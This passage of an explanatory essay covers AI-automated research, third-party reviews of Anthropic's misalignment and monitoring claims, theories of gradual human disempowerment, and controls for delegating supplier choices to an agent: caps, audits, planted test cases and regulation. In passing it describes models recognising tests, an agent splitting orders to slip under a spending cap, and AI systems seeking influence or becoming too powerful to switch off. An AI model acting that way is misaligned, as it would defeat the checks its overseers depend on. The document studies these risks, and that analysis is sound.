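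The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more direct test of research judgment, in which Claude tried to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Picking good next steps is a large part of research, but those choices are easier to judge than the choice of a direction for the year.

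If AI speeds up only the work that is easy to test, models will gain capabilities faster than researchers can establish that the models are safe. Anthropic has described a worse possibility, in which models build their successors. Rare cases of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could then pass from one generation to the next. The Decoder quotes the company's warning that these cases could end up "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Nobody has observed this happening.

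### When outside reviewers could not confirm a safety judgment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a company arguing that its models are safe before the outcome is known. The section on misalignment argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also argues, based on earlier models, the training process and tests, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, according to the report. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

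Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

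A judgment that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes less reassuring with each new model. Waiting doesn't improve that judgment much, because even an unsafe model could go a year without causing a catastrophe if it lacked the chance or the ability to do harm.

Waiting for evidence after a model's release helped in an earlier case. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since the model's release.

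Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily let the public check the result. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

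METR published its main conclusions. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

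### How people could lose influence gradually

Some researchers fear that delegation could weaken people's control over society without any single disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), gave an early account of how this might happen:

1. Organisations find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are.
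2. Machine learning widens the difference, because it improves by trying many things and keeping what scores well.
3. Companies and governments use it to raise profits, approval ratings and similar proxies, and for a time most people are better off.
4. The proxies drift away from what people wanted. People add new measures and rules to correct this, but these are proxies too.
5. Eventually the systems are too complicated for people to understand and too useful to switch off, and human judgment has little effect on where society is heading.

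(The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves.) In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said people might be unable to reverse such changes because they would have no other way of getting the work done and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a different place. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The argument then runs as follows:

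1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another.
2. Organisations that keep using people lose ground to those that don't.
3. As companies and governments come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people can still lobby for laws that suit them, for example, and AI-made news and entertainment can shape what voters ask for.
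5. People lose the means to reverse the process, perhaps permanently.

Better measurement would help with Christiano's problem but not necessarily with this one, because a government could know exactly what its citizens wanted and still have little reason to provide it.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Organisations pursue what they can measure | Strong, from executive pay to Robodebt's savings target |
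| AI improves faster at measurable goals | Fairly strong, though ability on other work is also rising quickly |
| AI replaces people's work | Partial: clear for some tasks, disputed for employment as a whole |
| Governments that need people less respond to them less | Indirect and disputed, from countries that live on oil |
| Corrections stop working | A forecast; past corrections were often late but did happen |
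| People can't reverse the change | A forecast |

Kulveit and colleagues make the comparison with oil. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxes, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less, although Norway still needs their work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will displace institutions. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may discover drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They don't want to preserve every such obstacle, and ask how drug testing could become faster. They think institutions provide stability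 but also need serious reform. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but their first tests suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Evidence from software companies fits both views. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools led to far more code but only modestly more finished software, as one would expect if people limit the pace. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew. Human review slows AI down only as long as people require it, and a firm under pressure from competitors may stop requiring it.

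Slow change would also be consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' account, which describes a gradual process, but it would give people more time to notice a problem and act. Their case would be stronger if organisations kept removing human approval after serious mistakes, or if governments became less responsive as wages supplied less of their revenue. Evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view would include agents continuing to fail at open-ended work, or organisations regularly taking back work that they had delegated badly. Commonwealth Bank did this when it reversed its job cuts while the staff were still there. Five years later, it would have had to find and train new staff.

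## Ways to delegate work whose results arrive late

A firm is more likely to be able to take back badly delegated work, as Commonwealth Bank did, if it plans for this before delegating. Suppose a firm lets an agent choose its suppliers, and the agent signs 50 contracts a month, worth $10,000 each. One in 20 goes wrong and wastes 40% of its price, so mistakes cost the firm 2% of what it spends on them all. The firm takes six months to discover that a contract is bad.

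### Limits on spending

The simplest protection is a cap on what the agent may spend. A firm that knows how much undiscovered loss it can tolerate can find the cap by rearranging the earlier formula:

highest monthly spending = tolerated loss / (share of spending lost × lag in months)

If the firm tolerates $60,000, the cap is 60,000 / (0.02 × 6), or $500,000 a month, which is what the agent already spends. But the firm's guesses at the inputs may be wrong.

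| Share of spending lost | Lag | Correct cap | Undiscovered loss if the firm spends $500,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| 2% | 6 months | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| 2% | 9 months | $333,000 | $90,000 |
| 4% | 6 months | $250,000 | $120,000 |
| 4% | 9 months | $167,000 | $180,000 |

Wrong guesses multiply. A loss rate twice as high as expected and a lag half as long again triple the loss.

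Even if the guesses are correct, $60,000 is only the average. The firm has about 15 undiscovered bad contracts at any time, and will often have more by chance. To stay within $60,000 nineteen times out of twenty, it would have to plan for an average of ten bad contracts, which lowers the cap to about $333,000. This assumes the contracts go wrong independently. If the agent sends half of its orders to one supplier that then goes bankrupt, the cap offers little protection, so the firm also needs a limit per supplier.

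A new agent has no record from which to estimate the loss rate, so the firm could start it on ten contracts a month. At that volume, the undiscovered loss would average no more than $60,000 even if a quarter of the contracts were bad. After six months the agent would have signed 60 contracts, and after twelve months the firm would know how all of them turned out. If none went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 5%, just low enough to justify the full $500,000.

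That caution costs $192,000 over a year if people keep 40 contracts a month and a human buyer costs $400 more per contract than the agent. Without it, if a quarter of the contracts turned out to be bad, an agent working at full volume would lose $300,000 before the first results arrived.

This arithmetic is the main argument for caps, although caps also worked in Andon Labs' trial of online businesses, where no business could lose more than its $1,000. A cap works best when the payment system enforces it, because an agent can forget or misread an instruction. An agent can also split a $40,000 order into four to stay under a cap on each order. What an agent is allowed to do can matter more than how advanced it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) points out in a framework for American bank examiners that a simple program with authority to start payments may be riskier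 than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

### Running the agent before it can act

Before the firm lets the agent sign contracts, it can have the agent and the human buyers each choose suppliers. The buyers should choose before they see the agent's choices, since even physicians sometimes gave up a right answer after seeing an AI's wrong one. The firm then signs the contracts its buyers chose and compares their choices with the agent's.

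Suppose the lists differ on 20 of 100 purchases over two months. An expert can examine those 20 without knowing who chose which supplier. The reviews cost $6,000 at $300 each, and the firm also forgoes $40,000 by not using the agent during the trial. The firm won't learn how the agent's 20 suppliers would have performed, because it never bought from them. The expert will also miss any mistakes that the agent and the buyers both made on the other 80 purchases.

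The firm can instead test the agent on old purchases whose results the firm already knows. But if the agent uses a language model and a supplier's bankruptcy made the news, the story may be in the model's training data, and the agent will then avoid that supplier without having predicted anything. A fair test needs purchases made after the training data ends, but for a recent model, few of those will have six months of results.

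Neither test shows how suppliers will behave later. Once they know that an agent reads their offers, they can write offers to please it.

### Planted test cases

A firm that has a person review the agent's choices needs to know how many bad ones that person catches. It can find out by slipping in invented offers with known defects, such as a price that doubles after the first year.

Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether they spotted them. The practice addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and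 colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. Planted cases can therefore keep a reviewer alert as well as measure their performance. Reading a supplier's offer is slower and takes more judgment than spotting a gun, so the effect may be smaller in an office.

Planted cases also help a firm estimate how many defects its reviewer missed. If the reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted defects and also found six real ones, there were probably about ten real defects in total. With only 20 planted cases, the reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so there could plausibly be seven to 17 real defects.

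The estimate assumes that real defects are as easy to spot as planted ones. Some defects don't show up in the file, such as a supplier's best engineer being about to resign, so a reviewer can't find them and nobody can plant examples of them. If the firm uses planted offers to test the agent, the agent may recognise them, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine simulation. The firm must also make sure nobody signs a contract with an invented supplier.

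### Random audits and records

An auditor can call a supplier's other customers and read the supplier's accounts within a month of signing, five months before the results are due. Suppose this costs $300 per contract and reveals 60% of the bad ones. If the firm audits every contract, it finds 60% of its mistakes after one month and the rest after six, an average lag of three months. The cap could then double to $1 million a month. But auditing 100 contracts would cost $30,000 a month, which is more than the $20,000 the mistakes would cost.

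Auditing ten random contracts a month costs $3,000 and catches only about one bad contract every three months. This saves at most $1,200 a month on average, which is less than the audits cost. The audits are mainly useful for measuring the failure rate. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 60 contracts over six months, the failure rate is probably no more than about 8%, after allowing for what the auditor misses. That supports a cap of $300,000 a month before most of the contracts have run long enough to show results.

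The auditor should check large contracts more often, provided the firm accounts for how they were picked when it estimates the total number of bad contracts. Suppose the auditor checks the month's five largest contracts and a random nine of the other 45, and finds one bad contract in each group. Because the auditor checked only one in five of the smaller contracts, the bad one found there represents five, and the best estimate for the month is six bad contracts, not two. If the agent or its managers can predict which contracts the auditor will pick, the sample no longer represents the rest.

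The firm should keep the offers the agent saw, the model's version, its instructions and its stated reasons, so that it can work out why a contract went wrong. The stated reasons may not be what drove the choice, so the other records matter more. The agent should also record a forecast, such as a 90% chance that deliveries will arrive on time. One late delivery doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but if suppliers with a 90% forecast deliver on time in only 70% of cases, the agent is overconfident.

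### Leaving some decisions to people at random

Audits can show that the agent makes mistakes, but not whether people would have made fewer. To compare the two, the firm can randomly assign ten of its 50 monthly purchases to human buyers. This costs $4,000 a month at the rate used earlier, and it keeps some buyers in practice. The Philippine hiring experiment also used random assignment to compare AI and human interviewers.

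A firm of this size would learn slowly. If 5% of the agent's contracts and 20% of the buyers' went wrong, six months of purchases would usually be enough to show the difference, but the firm would then have to wait another six months for the results. If the buyers' rate were 8% instead, the firm would need about 745 human decisions, which is more than six years' worth. By then it would have replaced the agent many times. The firm can learn faster by comparing a quantity such as days of delay, because a contract that is only a week late then provides information too. It can also use early measures in place of the final result, with the risks that the surrogate index carries.

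The comparison fails if managers quietly send the difficult purchases to people. It also leaves out suppliers that neither the agent nor the buyers would choose. The firm can learn about some of these suppliers by having the agent choose at random between its top two candidates when they look almost equal. The firm gives up little by doing this because the agent predicts that both will do well.

### Commitments that the firm can undo

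A firm can also reduce the cost of each mistake by placing a small trial order, signing a six-month contract instead of a twelve-month one, or paying in stages as the goods arrive.

Suppliers usually charge for this flexibility. In the example, a bad contract wastes $4,000. If a right to cancel halfway saves half of that, it saves $2,000 on one contract in 20, or $100 per contract on average. The firm should therefore pay no more than 1% extra for it. With an untested agent that might choose badly a quarter of the time, it could pay up to 5%. In its summary of the OCC framework, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that banks could use to decide how closely to control an agent. (The OCC uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general.)

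A trial order can mislead the buyer if the supplier takes more care with it than with later orders. A right to cancel doesn't help if nobody checks the results before the contract renews. Andon Market missed a similar check when nobody compared a worker's late arrivals with the handbook. Staged payments limit the damage only if the faults appear before the last payment.

### Making someone answer for late losses

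The agent's savings show immediately, but its losses take six months to appear. To count the expected losses from the start, the firm sets aside $10,000 in a reserve for each month's contracts and releases whatever is left once the results are known. The reserve settles at $60,000, and the department's reported saving falls from $20,000 a month to $10,000. For a fair comparison, the firm should hold a reserve against its human buyers' contracts too. Someone outside the department should set the amount, because the department will be tempted to underestimate its future losses.

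Warranties pass part of the loss to someone else. A supplier can promise refunds for faulty goods, and the company that sells the agent can agree to wait six months for part of its fee. Like legal liability, both arrangements fail if nobody can trace the fault or the other side can't pay.

The firm can also hold back part of a manager's bonus until the results arrive. This addresses the problem of managers leaving early, but it makes pay depend on luck. At 50 contracts a month, the firm should expect about 30 bad ones a year, and chance alone will often raise or lower that number by five or six. A manager who bears that risk will want higher pay.

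Regulators have applied both deferral and recovery to executives. In October 2025, British regulators shortened the minimum deferral of senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four and allowed banks to start paying them sooner. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2022 requires listed companies to take back executives' bonuses based on incorrect accounts. It covers the three financial years before the company had to correct its accounts, and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. The American rule would not apply to a bad choice of supplier, because a company can record a bad purchase correctly. The firm would have to write its own recovery terms into a purchasing manager's contract.

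Someone also has to be responsible for finding out how each contract ended. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that proving oversight takes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, and that an organisation chart isn't enough. When the reviewer changes jobs, a successor should take over the list of contracts whose results are still due. If the reviewer can't stop the agent, naming one gives the firm someone to blame without improving its control.

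### How banks check their models

Banks have long compared the predictions of their statistical models with what happened later. If a credit model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3% do, the bank has to find out why. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, calls this comparison outcomes analysis. A bank sets an error threshold in advance and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if the errors persistently exceed it.

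The regulators also recommend that banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may start sooner, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Independent experts should challenge the model, with enough standing in the bank to get it changed. All of these practices would work for the supplier agent, as long as it writes down forecasts that someone can compare with results.

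But the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It is also not enforceable, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The November framework for examiners does cover agents, but Morrison Foerster explain that it sets no requirements for banks. An American bank that delegates to agents therefore has detailed advice about checking them but no binding standard written for them.

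### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act goes further for some decisions about people. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, and its *Essential Services* page lists systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk too. An agent that chooses between supplier companies would not normally fall into either group.

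Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system has to:

- assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it;
- monitor it, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a serious enough risk;
- keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

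Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

| System for hiring or public benefits | When the duties apply |
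|---|---|
| On the market or in use from 2 December 2027 | At once |
| On the market or in use earlier | Only after a significant change to its design |
| On the market or in use earlier, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer could therefore use an older hiring system indefinitely without these duties, as long as its design stays much the same. The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

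The duty to inform people would have helped those in Michigan who learned of a decision too late to appeal. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is less useful, because if a bad decision takes six months to show, an organisation that keeps only the minimum will delete its logs just as someone needs them. The Act also requires the period to be suitable, which should mean keeping logs longer in such cases, but each organisation has to work out how long. Article 26 doesn't require random audits or a comparison with human decisions, so an employer could comply and still not know whether its system's decisions are good.

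### Decisions to keep with people

Some supplier choices don't fit any of these arrangements. If the agent picks a maker of brake parts and a faulty batch kills someone, no reserve or refund can make up for the death. The agent might also recommend replacing a local supplier that employs half a town with one that charges 8% less. The firm could measure the saving and count the lost jobs, and its directors might still disagree about whether the switch was right.

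The case for leaving the second decision to people is that its aim is in dispute. A director can hear from townspeople, explain the choice and lose their job over it. If many firms used the same agent, they might all drop their local suppliers in the same year without anyone deciding that this was a good idea. Leaving such decisions to people also preserves their disagreements, which can show a firm that an alternative exists.

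One argument against reserving decisions for people is that people also make bad ones. Officials chose Robodebt's method and kept it despite legal warnings. People are also slow, and a benefit applicant who waits three months for a careful decision may lose their home in the meantime. A director who approves 200 recommendations a week, at a minute each, decides in name only and has left the choice to the agent. A firm that wants people to decide has to reserve few enough cases that they have time to consider each one. If one contract in 50 goes to the director, that is one a month, and the director can spend two days on it.

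By contrast, everyone agrees that the brake parts must not fail. Whether a person or an agent should choose the supplier depends on which makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If tests show that the agent does, insisting on a person would lead to more deaths. The firm can also require both to approve, which helps most if they make different mistakes, but it would then reject more good suppliers. A second approval would help much less in choosing the town's supplier. Better forecasts of costs and job losses would help the director, but they couldn't determine how many jobs an 8% saving is worth.
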